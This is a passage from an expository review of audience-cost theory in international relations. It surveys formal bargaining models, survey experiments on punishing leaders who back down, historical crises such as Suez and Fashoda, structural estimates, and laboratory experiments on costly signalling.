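Leaders and the people who choose them may also want different things. Ashworth and Ramsay suggest that their preferences about war may be more similar in more representative regimes. In the example where war costs Home 50%, if the leader bears all of that cost, the best rule would keep the leader in office 90% of the time after fighting and 60% after settling. If the leader bears only a quarter of it, the figures would be 52.5% and 60%, so citizens should punish fighting more than settling. Where a leader is shielded from the costs of war, citizens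 may therefore be able to punish the leader but have little reason to punish retreat more than war.

### A number, a rule or another player

The models define audience costs differently. Fearon treats the cost as a fixed schedule that both sides know. Sawada and colleagues let the defender choose its size, up to a limit that depends largely on political institutions. Ashworth and Ramsay treat it as part of a rule that citizens would choose before the crisis.

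Liu (2021), in *Domestic Constraints in Crisis Bargaining*, lets the audience cost be any function of the settlement a leader accepts. Like Fey and Ramsay, he asks whether any bargaining procedure could guarantee peace. The answer again depends on what the strongest types expect from war, and now also on how much of the cost of war leaders bear. Audience costs don't appear in this condition because Liu counts peace as possible if any pattern of them would allow it, though he presents their absence as a surprise. He accepts that, where peace is possible, a mediator may still need the two states to design suitable audience costs.

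In Smith's and Slantchev's models, the audience is a player that decides after the crisis whether to keep the leader. Its decision can change whether a threat works. In the base game, a fixed audience cost of 15 prevented war by making even the low-resolve defender willing to fight rather than back down. If voters would instead forgive a leader for avoiding a war worth −10, the audience cost is zero. The low-resolve defender then yields, and the challenger foresees this and attacks, so the chance of war returns to 40%.

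## Do survey experiments find that the public punishes leaders who back down?

Theorists disagree about whether voters would forgive a retreat, and the question is hard to settle from past crises. If leaders expect punishment, they will avoid empty threats in the disputes where it would be heaviest, so the retreats historians can observe are probably those that drew less punishment. Tomz (2009), in *The Foundations of Domestic Audience Costs*, considers whether voters would punish an empty threat, ignore it, or even reward a leader for trying before giving in. To find out which is right, he invented a crisis and randomly varied what the president did in it.

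### The standard experiment

Tomz ran the experiment in 2004 on a representative sample of 1,127 American adults and published the results in 2007. Everyone read that one country had sent its military to take over a neighbour. Tomz randomly varied the attacker's strength, motives and political regime, and the invasion's effect on American safety and prosperity, so that the result would not depend on the details of one story. Half the respondents read that the president stayed out, and the rest read that the president threatened to use force and then did nothing. The attacker took over its neighbour in both versions, and respondents then rated how the president had handled the situation.

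Among those who read about the empty threat, 49% disapproved, compared with 33% of those who read that the president stayed out. Tomz measures the audience cost as the gap between the two groups, which is 16 percentage points (95% interval, 10 to 22). The gap can't come from respondents disliking the result, because the invasion succeeded in both cases.

Levy, McKoy and colleagues summarize the reasons Tomz's respondents gave for disapproving of a president who backed down in *Backing Out or Backing In?* (2015). About 72% objected that the president had said one thing and done another. The figure is 61% without those who thought the president incompetent for misreading the situation. Most worried about the country's reputation for resolve, while a minority objected to the dishonesty itself.

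Tomz also found that the audience cost increases with military escalation. But Trager and Vavreck point out that it increased only after fighting had started. Adding a display of force to a verbal threat made no detectable difference. This fits poorly with Fearon's war of attrition model, in which leaders commit themselves through audience costs that grow before anyone attacks.

### Stronger words, and the alternative of war

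Trager and Vavreck tested whether a president could increase the penalty for backing down through words alone. Their first experiment, in 2006, had 10,400 American respondents. Approval was 40% for a president who stayed out of the conflict, 25% for one who said that the United States would "not tolerate" the invasion and then did nothing, and 16% for one who said that the military would protect the smaller country and then did nothing. The specific promise therefore lowered approval by about 24 points and the vague one by about 15. Leaders seem to have some control over the size of the penalty, as Fearon's models require, but comparing two phrases can't show that the penalty keeps growing through a long crisis.

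Their second experiment, on 2,500 registered voters in October 2008, added endings in which the president went to war. In these endings, the war lasted a year, killed more than 4,000 American troops, and either drove the invader out or failed to do so.

| What the president did | Approval |
|---|---|
| Stayed out | 35% |
| Promised protection, then backed down | 24% |
| Promised protection, fought and failed | 40% |
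| Promised protection, fought and succeeded | 55% |

Even a failed war was 16 points more popular than backing down, which is the comparison that matters for lock-in.

In the base game, each side has an even chance of winning, so these figures imply an average approval of 47.5% after war, 23.5 points more than after retreat. The low-resolve defender, for whom war is worth −10, would fight after a public threat if each point of approval were worth more than about 0.43 to it, or about 1% of the value it places on the prize. A survey of voters can't measure what a point of approval is worth to a leader, so we can't use it to determine whether a public threat would commit a real leader to fighting.

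The survey format may also explain some of the approval for a failed war. Respondents read about the whole war in a few lines, without seeing a year of casualty reports or hearing any argument over whether it was worth fighting. Trager and Vavreck acknowledge that the lack of a real political context limits how far their findings apply.

Approval also varied with the president's party. Approval of Democratic presidents was 37% for staying out and 47% for losing a war, while approval of Republicans was 34% in both cases. Trager and Vavreck suggest that voters expect Democrats to avoid war and so infer that a Democrat who fights had a good reason. The groups were small, and the 12-point difference in approval between the parties after a lost war was not statistically significant, although a 19-point difference in disapproval was.

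### How large is the gap?

| Experiment | Stayed out | Backed down | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomz, 2004 (disapproval) | 33% | 49% | 16 |
| Trager and Vavreck, 2006, vague threat (approval) | 40% | 25% | 15 |
| Trager and Vavreck, 2006, specific threat (approval) | 40% | 16% | 24 |
| Trager and Vavreck, 2008, specific threat (approval) | 35% | 24% | 11 |
| Levy and colleagues, 2014 (approval) | 51% | 29% | 22 |

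All five comparisons show a penalty for backing down, but its size varies a lot. The penalty for backing down from the promise to protect the smaller country was 24 points in 2006 and only 11 in 2008. Trager and Vavreck don't compare the two experiments directly because they framed the situation slightly differently in each. If small changes in framing can move the result this much, it would be unwise to use any one of these gaps as the audience cost in a model.

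A meta-analysis of survey experiments could estimate the average effect and test whether journals have favoured studies that found a large one. Shiping Tang published a "quasi-metaanalysis" of audience costs in 2026, but it covers evidence from cases, so it can't provide an average for surveys. Sawada and colleagues cite it together with a 2026 review by Hiroyuki Hoshiro, *Thirty Years of the Audience Cost Theory*. In their reading, there is less evidence that audience costs are large enough to commit a leader than that they exist. The studies they cite for this include a 2021 article by Sarah Croco, Michael Hanmer and Jared McDonald, which re-examined audience costs in more realistic settings.

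### Broken promises or unwelcome threats?

The gap in the standard experiment may combine the inconsistency and belligerence costs described earlier. Levy and colleagues varied the president's words and actions separately. The president either promised to stay out or threatened to send troops, and then either used force or didn't. They recruited 2,226 Americans through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The sample was younger, more male and better educated than the population, but the results were similar within subgroups.

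| | President did not use force | President used force |
|---|---|---|
| Promised to stay out | 51% approved | 41% approved |
| Threatened force | 29% approved | 53% approved |

The president lost 22 points for backing out of a threat and 12 for "backing in" to a war after promising to stay out. Levy and colleagues conclude that people punish inconsistency in either direction.

The four figures also give a rough split between the penalties for inconsistency and belligerence. Suppose respondents deduct one amount for breaking a promise of either kind and another for making a threat. A president who backs out loses both amounts compared with one who stays out, so the two amounts add up to 22 points. A president who backs in loses only the first amount, and one who threatens and fights loses only the second, so the first is 12 points larger. The penalties are then 17 points for inconsistency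 and 5 for the threat. Only the inconsistency penalty would give the president a reason to carry out the threat.

This split depends on a result that did not replicate. *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022) repeated the experiment in the summer of 2021 and again found a penalty for backing out, but none for backing in. If we keep the 22-point gap for backing out and set the gap for backing in to zero, the split becomes 11 points for inconsistency and 11 for the threat. The 2016 experiment by Kertzer and Brutger also suggests that the standard design may overestimate how much people care about inconsistency.

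In Trager and Vavreck's second experiment, presidents had their highest approval when their threat made the attacker withdraw, so the experiment does not show that voters dislike threats in general. The successful threat saved the smaller country without loss to the United States, and respondents may have forgiven the threat because it worked.

Another difficulty is that the president who stays out in these experiments usually announces it in advance and then keeps that promise. Levy and colleagues note that a real leader could say nothing. If voters give credit for keeping a promise to stay out, the usual comparison overstates what a leader loses by making an empty threat instead of staying silent.

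### Do voters care about the country's reputation?

Levy and colleagues asked respondents whether the president's behaviour had made other countries less likely to believe American threats and promises. Concern about this loss of credibility helped explain the punishment for both kinds of inconsistency, while judgements of the president's competence and of America's general reputation explained less. But respondents answered these questions after reading the whole story, and those who already disapproved of the president may have answered every question more negatively.

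Duck of Minerva's *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019) describes a more direct test. Some Americans read a story about their own president, and others read one about a named foreign leader. Respondents also minded when the foreign leader backed down, which they should not have done if voters punish a retreat only because it damages their own country's reputation. The gap between ratings of leaders who stayed out and leaders who backed down was smaller for foreign leaders, but almost entirely because respondents thought less of a foreign leader who stayed out than of a president who did.

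The result shows that the usual gap can appear without concern for the country's reputation, though it doesn't show that Americans ignore that reputation. Respondents may simply dislike people who break their word, or think that a leader who backs down has handled the crisis badly. *What is the mechanism underlying audience costs?* (2019) also questions the reputation explanation and criticizes earlier vignettes, the short stories used in these surveys, for not separating different mechanisms.

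### Can a leader explain the retreat?

The largest effect in these experiments came from giving the president a good excuse for backing out. Levy and colleagues told some respondents that the president had received new information suggesting that involvement was not in America's interest, and that military experts agreed. Approval for backing out rose from 29% to 65%, which was 14 points higher than approval for staying out from the start and 12 points higher than approval for carrying out the threat.

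A president who cared only about approval would retreat if this excuse were available. Without it, following through was 24 points more popular than backing out, so the president would fight. An earlier experiment by Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz (2012) pointed the same way, with 39% approval for a justified retreat and 33% for staying out, but the difference was not statistically significant.

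New information helped less when the president went to war after promising to stay out. Approval rose from 41% to 51%, about the same as for a president who had threatened force and used it. Levy and colleagues found that even when the story mentioned no new information, respondents were 8 points more likely to assume the president had some when backing in than when backing out. This may partly explain why respondents punished backing in less to begin with.

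Trager and Vavreck also tested whether an explanation from the president would reduce the audience cost, and found that it did not. In their experiment, the president said only that force was not in the country's interest at the time and promised to use diplomacy instead. In Levy and colleagues' experiment, the president had new intelligence and the support of military experts. Levy and colleagues tested these two factors separately in a follow-up survey and found that each reduced the punishment, intelligence slightly more than expert support.

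Respondents had no particular reason to doubt the new information, because it was part of the story. A real president would have to persuade voters that it existed, possibly against an opposition with its own access to intelligence. If voters believed every such claim, a low-resolve government could threaten force, claim to have new intelligence when challenged, and retreat without being punished. A foreign government that expected this would have no reason to believe the threat. Audience costs can therefore constrain a leader only if voters are likely to recognize a false excuse, which gives the press and the opposition a larger role than they have in the standard experiment.

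According to *Backing up, not backing down* (2019), leaders often replace a threatened attack with something milder, such as sanctions. The paper examines whether this reduces the penalty, whereas the standard experiment includes only a threat followed by complete inaction.

### Other countries, and what politicians expect

Most of this evidence comes from Americans reading about an American president. *Audience Costs Among the British Public* reports an experiment on 2,235 people in Britain, which also found audience costs of varying size. Sawada and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Xiaojun Li and Dingding Chen of an authoritarian regime as consistent with audience costs. But a survey of the public doesn't measure how the insiders in Weeks's account of autocracies would react.

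Audience costs can discourage bluffing only if leaders expect them. In 2006, Tomz and three students interviewed 75 members of the British House of Commons, 47 of whom took part in a version of the experiment. Of those who read about a prime minister who made an empty threat, 59% expected most voters to disapprove, compared with 15% of those who read about one who stayed out. Because the sample was small, the 95% interval for this 44-point gap is wide, from 19 to 66 points, though even 19 points would be substantial.

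Tomz also asked the politicians whether a democratic leader or a dictator would be more likely to lose power after backing down. About 46% chose the democratic leader, 32% chose the dictator and 22% saw no difference. The democratic leader's lead could be due to chance. Those who chose the dictator argued that an autocrat can't share the blame and depends on looking strong. Many also mentioned that ousted dictators are often killed. If foreign governments think the same way, they have little reason to find a threat more credible just because it comes from a democracy.

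### From approval to office

A drop in approval matters to a leader mainly if it makes losing office more likely. Respondents in the experiments give their opinion immediately after a story about a single crisis, whereas voters may vote years later and also consider the economy and many other issues. Trager and Vavreck treat approval as a guide to presidents' incentives because it is closely related to election results, but they did not measure votes.

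Trager and Vavreck also cite a 2004 study by Giacomo Chiozza and Hein Goemans of how long leaders stayed in power. Democratic leaders who won a concession in a crisis could not expect to last longer than those who fought or stayed out, nor could leaders who won wars expect to outlast those who lost them. These results fit poorly with the surveys, where winning a concession or a war was much more popular than the alternatives. Trager and Vavreck suggest that crises may have little effect on elections, or that leaders may fight only the wars they expect to win or to survive politically. The second explanation is the same selection problem that led Tomz to use invented crises.

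## Do audience costs show up in the record of real crises?

Survey respondents disapprove of hypothetical presidents who back down, but counting how often real leaders suffered for backing down would be misleading, as Schultz explained in *Looking for Audience Costs* (2001). Leaders avoid larger penalties more carefully and so incur them less often, which is the selection problem that led Tomz to use hypothetical crises. In the base game with only deterrable challengers, an audience cost of 15 prevents every war, and no leader ever incurs it.

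### What a count of punished leaders would miss

Suppose two countries each face 100 disputes in which a leader with low resolve could bluff, and half of all bluffs fail. In 20 of each country's disputes, the leader would have an excuse for retreating that voters would accept, such as new intelligence. If a leader retreats without an excuse, voters in the lenient country remove the leader 10% of the time, and voters in the strict country do so 50% of the time. Leaders in the lenient country bluff in every dispute. Leaders in the strict country bluff only in the 20 disputes where they have an excuse and in four others where they misjudge the risk.

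| | Lenient voters | Strict voters |
|---|---|---|
| Bluffs | 100 | 24 |
| Retreats with an excuse | 10 | 10 |
| Retreats without an excuse | 40 | 2 |
| Leaders removed | 4 | 1 |
| Removals per retreat | 8% | 8% |

A historian who counted removals would conclude that the lenient voters were harsher. Dividing removals by retreats doesn't solve the problem, because most leaders who still retreat in the strict country have an excuse. The strict voters' main effect is to prevent 76 bluffs, which therefore leave no crisis to study.

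Schultz recommended tracing how leaders reasoned in individual crises. He also compared how often targets resisted threats from different kinds of government, which can be done even when no one backs down.

### The search through past crises

In *The Cost of Empty Threats*, Snyder and Borghard (2011) reviewed crises since 1945 in which a democracy threatened an authoritarian state, and closely studied those that looked most favourable to audience cost theory. In each, they asked whether the threat was clear, whether and why voters punished the leader, and whether the target had considered the leader's position at home. They found no clear case in which the public opposed using force before the threat and then punished the leader for not using it, which would have been the most convincing evidence for the theory.

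Britain and France issued a clear ultimatum in the Suez crisis of 1956. After Egypt nationalised the canal and Israel invaded Egypt, they gave both countries twelve hours to withdraw ten miles from the canal. They also demanded that Egypt let their troops occupy positions along it, and threatened to intervene if either country refused. Egypt refused. Britain and France bombed Egyptian airfields and landed a small force, but stopped on 6 November after the United States threatened to block Britain's access to emergency credit.

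In September, 49% of British voters opposed sending an ultimatum and 34% favoured it. In early November, 44% thought the military action was wrong and 37% thought it was right. After the ceasefire, 53% agreed with how the prime minister, Anthony Eden, had handled the situation. In December, 53% approved of accepting the ceasefire, while 34% thought the operation should have continued. Eden resigned in January because of ill health, and his party increased its majority at the next election. The opposition had attacked the use of force from the start, and the few members of Eden's party who objected to the withdrawal had been hawkish before the ultimatum.

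Suez shows that voters may forgive a retreat from a war they dislike. It is weaker evidence about empty threats in general, because Britain and France used force before they stopped. Snyder and Borghard reply that a token use of force should have increased the penalty, as it did in Tomz's survey. But American pressure also gave Eden an obvious reason to stop, so he resembles the leaders with an excuse in the invented table.

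Voters punished President Carter for his handling of the Iran hostage crisis. He threatened military action in April 1980, called off a rescue mission a week later and lost the election in November. But in a poll taken before the threat, 77% of respondents thought it had been a big mistake not to give Iran an ultimatum at the start. Snyder and Borghard conclude that voters punished Carter for a weak policy rather than for failing to carry out his threat. They found no direct complaints about the gap between his words and actions, although they acknowledge that pollsters hadn't asked about it.

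In *Audience Costs: An Historical Analysis* (2012), the historian Marc Trachtenberg studied about a dozen crises between great powers that involved at least one democracy and ended without war. He looked for leaders who deliberately used public statements to commit themselves, and for opponents who concluded that those leaders could no longer back down. He found little sign of either and argued that other factors explained the outcomes better.

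One of Trachtenberg's cases is the Fashoda crisis of 1898, in which Britain demanded that a French expedition leave the upper Nile. The British prime minister, Lord Salisbury, published the diplomatic correspondence, and Schultz quoted observers who thought this had committed Britain to its position. Trachtenberg argues that Salisbury published it to satisfy a public that was already belligerent, and that British military preparations made France give way.

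### The defenders' reply

In *Audience Costs Theory and Its Audiences* (2012), Slantchev agrees with Trachtenberg about what made France yield at Fashoda but rejects his wider conclusion. Trachtenberg finds that leaders prefer vague or private threats because they don't want public opinion to constrain them. Slantchev replies that public opinion could constrain them only if retreating from a clear public threat were costly.

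He also points to a case in which a government did incur that cost. During the Moroccan crisis of 1911, the German foreign secretary, Alfred von Kiderlen-Wächter, aroused nationalist feeling at home with his threats. The government then suffered serious political damage for accepting a settlement that Germans saw as humiliating. In an earlier and milder British case, the prime minister, Lord Palmerston, failed in 1864 to carry out a threat to Prussia and Austria over the duchies of Schleswig and Holstein. The House of Lords censured him and the House of Commons narrowly declined to do so, but he remained prime minister until he died.

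Slantchev also thinks Trachtenberg has too little evidence about what opponents believed. In the 1878 crisis between Britain and Russia, for example, Trachtenberg relies on the Russian ambassador in London, who advised his government not to let warlike British opinion provoke it. The ambassador's advice doesn't show whether the Russian government thought public opinion had made it harder for Britain to compromise.

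Gartzke and Lupu, in *Still Looking for Audience Costs* (2012), are ambivalent about the theory but doubt that archives can refute it. A leader who plans to use public opinion as a constraint has good reason not to write the plan down, since voters who learned of it might not cooperate. Leaders may also sense how the public is likely to react to their words without ever saying so.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an audience cost. In September 1959 the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, published letters about a border dispute with China that the Indian public had known nothing about. The resulting outcry made concessions harder, and the two countries went to war in 1962. Slantchev sees this as an example of the audience-cost mechanism. Snyder and Borghard disagree. They argue that Indians opposed concessions because they saw China as an aggressor, not because they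 cared whether Nehru kept his word. They add that Nehru was a hawk throughout and needed no pressure from the public.

Fearon's model requires only that the audience costs of retreat rise as a crisis goes on, whatever the voters' reasons for imposing them. India seems to fit the model, since the outcry followed publication. Carter's case fits it poorly, because voters were demanding tougher action before he threatened it. But even in India, audience costs didn't make the threat work. Slantchev argues that China attacked because it believed Nehru could not concede.

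Selection can explain why historians find so few leaders who paid for an empty threat. It doesn't explain why they find so little trace of audience costs in threats that succeeded, because fear of punishment doesn't remove those cases from the record. If audience costs made these threats credible, some targets should have considered the threatening leader's position at home before giving way. Slantchev can cite the Soviet foreign minister Andrei Gromyko, who warned that putting missiles in Cuba would cause President Kennedy political trouble at home, but Khrushchev showed little interest. Missing documents may explain some of the gap, especially for authoritarian governments. Still, defenders of the theory haven't produced a comparable set of cases in which targets reasoned as it predicts.

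### How often do states tie their hands?

If leaders avoid clear threats because they fear being trapped, audience costs may exist but do little to persuade opponents. In his 2025 book *Untied Hands*, Reiter makes this argument about most ways of tying hands. He argues that governments usually value the freedom to stay out of the wrong war more than the extra credibility. He doesn't claim that tying hands never works or never happens, and he thinks leaders avoid some methods precisely because they would work.

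Reiter finds that every alliance treaty since 1945 contains wording that lets a member stay out of an ally's war without clearly breaking the treaty. Governments that want a firmer commitment sometimes add public statements, but they try to commit themselves no more than necessary. He also disputes Schelling's account of small garrisons such as the one in Berlin, arguing that Presidents Truman, Eisenhower and Kennedy did not send small forces to Europe to tie their hands. A rare exception, in his view, was President Johnson, who believed in 1964 that an alliance obliged the United States to defend South Vietnam.

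Earlier research on verbal threats reached a similar conclusion. Snyder and Borghard report that Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing studied crises across the twentieth century and found no threat that created a new commitment for its sender. Leaders left the time, place or form of their response vague, and nearly all who did issue clear ultimatums were already prepared to fight.

The evidence from treaties is less conclusive about audience costs. A loophole may let a government stay out of a war without breaking the letter of a treaty, but voters who think their country promised to defend an ally could still punish their leader.

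Fearon expected leaders to prefer tied hands to sunk costs, but Reiter finds the reverse. The stakes might matter. In the base game, when one challenger in five can't be deterred, locking in is worth 30 on average to a low-resolve defender. If war were worth −200 to that defender and nothing else changed, the average would fall to 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × (−200) = −8, and the defender would do better to make no threat and give up the prize if attacked. Reiter's evidence comes largely from the Cold War, when a war between the superpowers could have destroyed both, so his conclusion may apply less well to disputes where the worst outcome is a small war.

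### Do targets resist some governments less?

The second way around the selection problem is to look at how targets respond. If audience costs make threats more believable, targets should resist less often when the government threatening them has larger audience costs. In *Autocratic Audience Costs*, Weeks tests this using the Militarized Interstate Disputes data, which record threats and uses of force between states since 1816. For disputes between 1946 and 1999, she estimates the chance that a target responded with military action, controlling for factors such as military strength, distance and alliances.

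| Government that began the dispute | Estimated chance of resistance |
|---|---|
| Established democracy | about 27% |
| Single-party regime | about 27% |
| Monarchy run by a ruling family | about 27% |
| Military regime | 37% |
| New democracy | 44% |
| Personal dictatorship | 48% |

When Weeks groups all autocracies together, she finds, as earlier researchers had, that targets resist democracies less than autocracies. When she separates autocracies by type, single-party regimes do about as well as democracies. The gap between democracies and personal dictatorships is statistically clear, but the estimate for military regimes is too imprecise to distinguish them from democracies. Weeks argues that Schultz's theory can't explain the success of single-party regimes, because they usually ban the public opposition that the theory depends on.

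Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser (2012), in *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility*, found that the data sets researchers had used to compare regimes contained few real threats. A state can enter the dispute data by using force without demanding anything. Weeks's measure also counts a target that doesn't respond with force as not resisting, even if it conceded nothing. Downes and Sechser used a separate collection of explicit military threats that demanded some change from the target, and found that democracies' threats succeeded no more often than those of other states. Researchers who corrected errors in the dispute data in 2017 also found no differences between regimes in how often targets resisted.

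These results leave little support for the claim that democracies have a general advantage in making credible threats. They are compatible with Weeks's conclusion that most autocracies threaten as credibly as democracies, but the 2017 correction casts doubt on her finding that personal dictatorships threaten less credibly.

Better data alone would not settle the matter. Gartzke and Lupu point out that whatever made a country democratic might also make its threats effective. Even if democracy itself were responsible, the cause might not be audience costs. Snyder and Borghard suggest that democracies might analyse policy better and so choose their targets more carefully.

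In *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals* (2019), Azusa Katagiri and Eric Min measured a target's beliefs more directly. They used statistical learning to analyse more than 18,000 declassified documents from the Berlin crisis of 1958–63, and compared Soviet public statements, private statements and material actions with the White House's assessments of Soviet resolve. Actions affected those assessments most, followed by private statements and then public ones. Public statements were also noisier, which made it harder for officials to pick out a real signal.

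If audience costs were the main source of credibility, public statements should have mattered more than private ones. Weeks's account of Khrushchev's removal suggests that he had an audience among his colleagues, even if, as an autocrat, he had little to fear from his public. The study covers only one crisis and one target, so public threats may matter more elsewhere.

### Estimating costs that leaders never paid

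Structural estimation is another way to deal with selection. Researchers write down a crisis bargaining game and leave some payoffs, including the audience cost, as unknown numbers. They search for the values that make the game's predictions match what governments did. A leader's decision not to start a dispute is also evidence, because the game's predictions cover it too.

The base game can show how an audience cost might be recovered without observing any punishment. A low-resolve defender that values the prize at 40 bluffs only some of the time if bluffing and staying silent are equally attractive. If challengers attack a share r of the defenders that make a threat, and the audience cost is A, then

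(1 − r) × 40 = r × A.

If we observed challengers attacking eight in nine of those defenders, we could infer that the audience cost, A, was 5. But this inference depends on the game and its other payoffs being right. If we used 44 for the value of the prize, the same behaviour would imply an audience cost of 5.5.

Kurizaki and Whang (2015) applied this approach to disputes between 1919 and 1939. In their game, a challenger decides whether to threaten a target, and only the challenger can incur an audience cost. They estimated that democracies faced larger audience costs and that these costs made targets more likely to give way. They also found that larger audience costs discouraged states from starting disputes, as the selection argument predicts. But they assumed that a country's audience cost varies linearly with its democracy score, so we can't tell from their estimates whether some other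 feature of a country matters more.

In *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (2018), Casey Crisman-Cox and Michael Gibilisco estimate a separate audience cost for each country without assuming that it depends on democracy. They use monthly records of 179 pairs of countries from 1993 to 2007. Each month, both countries choose a peaceful, crisis-level or war-level action, and the more hostile choice determines whether they begin the next month in peace, crisis or war. A country incurs its audience cost if it lowers the level of hostility while its opponent maintains or raises it.

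All the estimates imply that backing down is costly. Democracies have larger audience costs on average, but the rank correlation between democracy scores and audience costs is only 0.18. South Korea's estimated cost is close to North Korea's. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco suggest that voters in countries with a dangerous rival may allow their leaders more freedom to avoid a war.

They then ask what would happen in the fitted game if one country's audience cost increased. They count each pair of countries twice, raising a different country's cost each time.

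| Effect of a larger audience cost for one country | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| That country backs down less often | 78% |
| Its opponent backs down more often | 75% |
| That country starts more disputes | 81% |
| Its opponent starts fewer disputes | 84% |
| The two countries spend more time at peace | 65% |

A country with a larger audience cost is more willing to start a dispute because it expects the other side to yield. Its opponents are less willing to start one for the same reason, and this effect is usually larger. If both countries' costs increase equally, peace becomes more common in 80% of pairs.

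These percentages come from solving the fitted game with different costs, not from observing changes in real countries' audience costs. The estimates also cover more than a penalty for breaking a public threat. In this game a country can incur the cost without having threatened anyone, and the other side's target can incur it too. Anything that makes backing down first unpleasant, including a loss of reputation abroad, could therefore raise the estimate. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco say they take no position on where the cost comes from, so their results can't answer Snyder and Borghard's objection that voters care more about policy than consistency.

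The two structural studies reach opposite conclusions about whether a larger audience cost makes a country start fewer disputes or more. They cover different periods, and countries meet only once in Kurizaki and Whang's model but expect to meet again in Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco's. The base game can produce either result. When all challengers were deterrable, raising the audience cost from 5 to 15 increased the share of defenders that made a threat from 47% to 100%, because the larger cost committed them to carrying out their threats, which made the threats work. When nine in ten challengers were undeterrable, a cost of 5 was enough to stop low-resolve defenders from making threats. A larger audience cost should therefore reduce threats where it mainly discourages bluffing, and increase them where it makes opponents give way.

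## Do adversaries read costly signals as the theory says they should?

A costly signal can deter a challenger only if the challenger draws the right conclusion from it. Historians can seldom check this, because a government's true resolve often remains uncertain long after a crisis. In a laboratory, researchers assign each player's resolve, so they can compare it with what the opponent believes.

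### Beliefs in a laboratory crisis

Tingley and Wang (2010), in *Belief Updating in Sequential Games of Two-Sided Incomplete Information*, had 96 students play a crisis bargaining game. The first player could challenge or stay out, and the second could resist or concede. If the second player resisted, the first could fight or back down. Each player's resolve was represented by a private value for war, drawn at random around an average of zero. Students changed partners after every game and earned about $7 on average, plus $10 for taking part.

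A successful challenge was worth 0.5 points. A challenger who backed down lost 0.1 points in some sessions and 0.3 in others. The 0.1-point penalty was so small that every first player should have challenged, so a challenge should have revealed nothing about the player's value. With the 0.3-point penalty, only players with a value above −0.72 should have challenged, and the opponent's estimate of their value should have risen from 0 to 0.94. After each move, students estimated their opponent's value and earned more if they were close.

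| Opponent's move | True average, high cost | Estimate, high cost | True average, low cost | Estimate, low cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenged | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| Stayed out | −1.87 | −1.44 | −1.80 | −1.16 |
| Resisted | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| Conceded | −1.88 | −1.36 | −1.93 | −1.19 |

Students estimated a challenger's resolve to be higher when the penalty for backing down was larger. The difference was 0.19, far below the predicted 0.94, mainly because of how the challengers behaved. Some stayed out when the penalty was small, and others bluffed when it was large. The students' estimates were close to the true average resolve of those who challenged.

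After the other three moves, students shifted their estimates only 62% to 77% of the way from zero to the true average. Tingley and Wang call this conservative updating. Part of the shortfall arose because students sometimes ignored the move altogether. After a concession, about a third of the estimates were exactly zero, so the rest must have averaged about −2.0 in the high-cost sessions and −1.8 in the low-cost ones, close to the truth.

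None of these conservative estimates could help a student play better. If the opponent had stayed out or conceded, the game was already over, and a challenger who met resistance needed to know only their own value to decide whether to fight. Only the estimate after a challenge affected a later choice, and students got it roughly right, which supports the theory fairly well.

### Players who looked at their own risks

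The newest laboratory evidence is less favourable. In *Team Equilibrium in Crisis Bargaining Games*, Kim, Palfrey and Zeidel (2025) had 334 participants play a simpler game, earning about $32 each on average. The sender is strong or weak with equal probability, knows which, and either escalates or concedes. If it escalates, the receiver fights or concedes. A player that concedes loses a fixed amount to the other. In a fight, a strong sender always wins and a weak one always loses, and each side risks an extra amount on the result.

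As in the earlier bluffing equilibria, a weak sender bluffs and the receiver fights at rates that keep each other indifferent. The bluffing rate therefore depends on the receiver's extra risk, not the sender's, and the fighting rate depends on the sender's. The table shows the results when individuals played, with the equilibrium prediction in brackets.

| Loss from conceding | Sender's extra risk | Receiver's extra risk | Weak senders that bluffed | Receivers that fought |
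|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 5 | 62% (20%) | 72% (80%) |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 32% (33%) | 59% (33%) |
| 3 | 15 | 15 | 39% (71%) | 34% (29%) |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 75% (67%) | 39% (67%) |

Senders bluffed more and receivers fought more when their own extra risk was small. Across all the data, perfect Bayesian equilibrium predicted choices worse than a coin toss. This casts doubt on the base game's result that the low-resolve defender bluffs one time in nine whether its signal carries a small sunk cost or a small audience cost. Real players would probably bluff less as the cost to them rose.

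The receivers may still have read the signals correctly. Kim and colleagues didn't ask players what they believed, and their best-fitting model assumes that players update by Bayes' rule and anticipate each other's behaviour. In that model, players sometimes choose the worse option, but less often than the better one. In the game in the first row, about 61% of escalating senders were strong. Fighting was the better choice unless that share exceeded 83%, and most receivers fought. In the last row, the share was about 56% and the threshold was 60%, so fighting was slightly better, but most receivers conceded.

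Five-person teams that decided by majority vote responded more strongly to differences in payoffs than individuals did, but their choices were no closer to the equilibrium overall. Other teams needed a unanimous vote to concede, and as receivers they fought between 55% and 100% of the time, depending on the game. To make a government with that rule concede, a signal would have to convince its most sceptical member.

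### A payment that receivers ignored

*Are Costly Signals More Credible?* (Quek 2016) tested sunk costs in games played for money, online and in a laboratory. Senders were randomly assigned high or low resolve and could make a threat for free or pay a cost of 2 on a scale from 0 to 10. The game had a single separating equilibrium.

High-resolve senders paid more often, but receivers did not use this information. They were equally likely to yield whether or not the sender had paid. Free threats deterred 51% of receivers online and 56% in the laboratory, although choosing not to pay should have made a sender look irresolute. An earlier deterrence experiment by Dustin Tingley and Barbara Walter also suggested that costless messages can matter to receivers.

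People can make the opposite mistake too. *Real-effort and Communication* (Bradley, 2024) varied how much effort it took to send a promise in a trust experiment. Recipients more often trusted promises that took more effort, although their senders were no more trustworthy. When asked directly, recipients did not rate those promises as more reliable. What people say about a signal may therefore be a poor guide to how they would act on it, a reason for caution with the surveys that follow.

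### Which costs impress an observer?

Quek later compared sunk, installment, tied-hands and reducible costs in a survey of 1,707 American adults. Respondents read that country X had threatened war unless country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. The signal's cost to X was 0, 2 or 10, where 10 meant "extremely costly". Each respondent saw one kind of cost at one level and rated how likely X was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

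| Kind of cost | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

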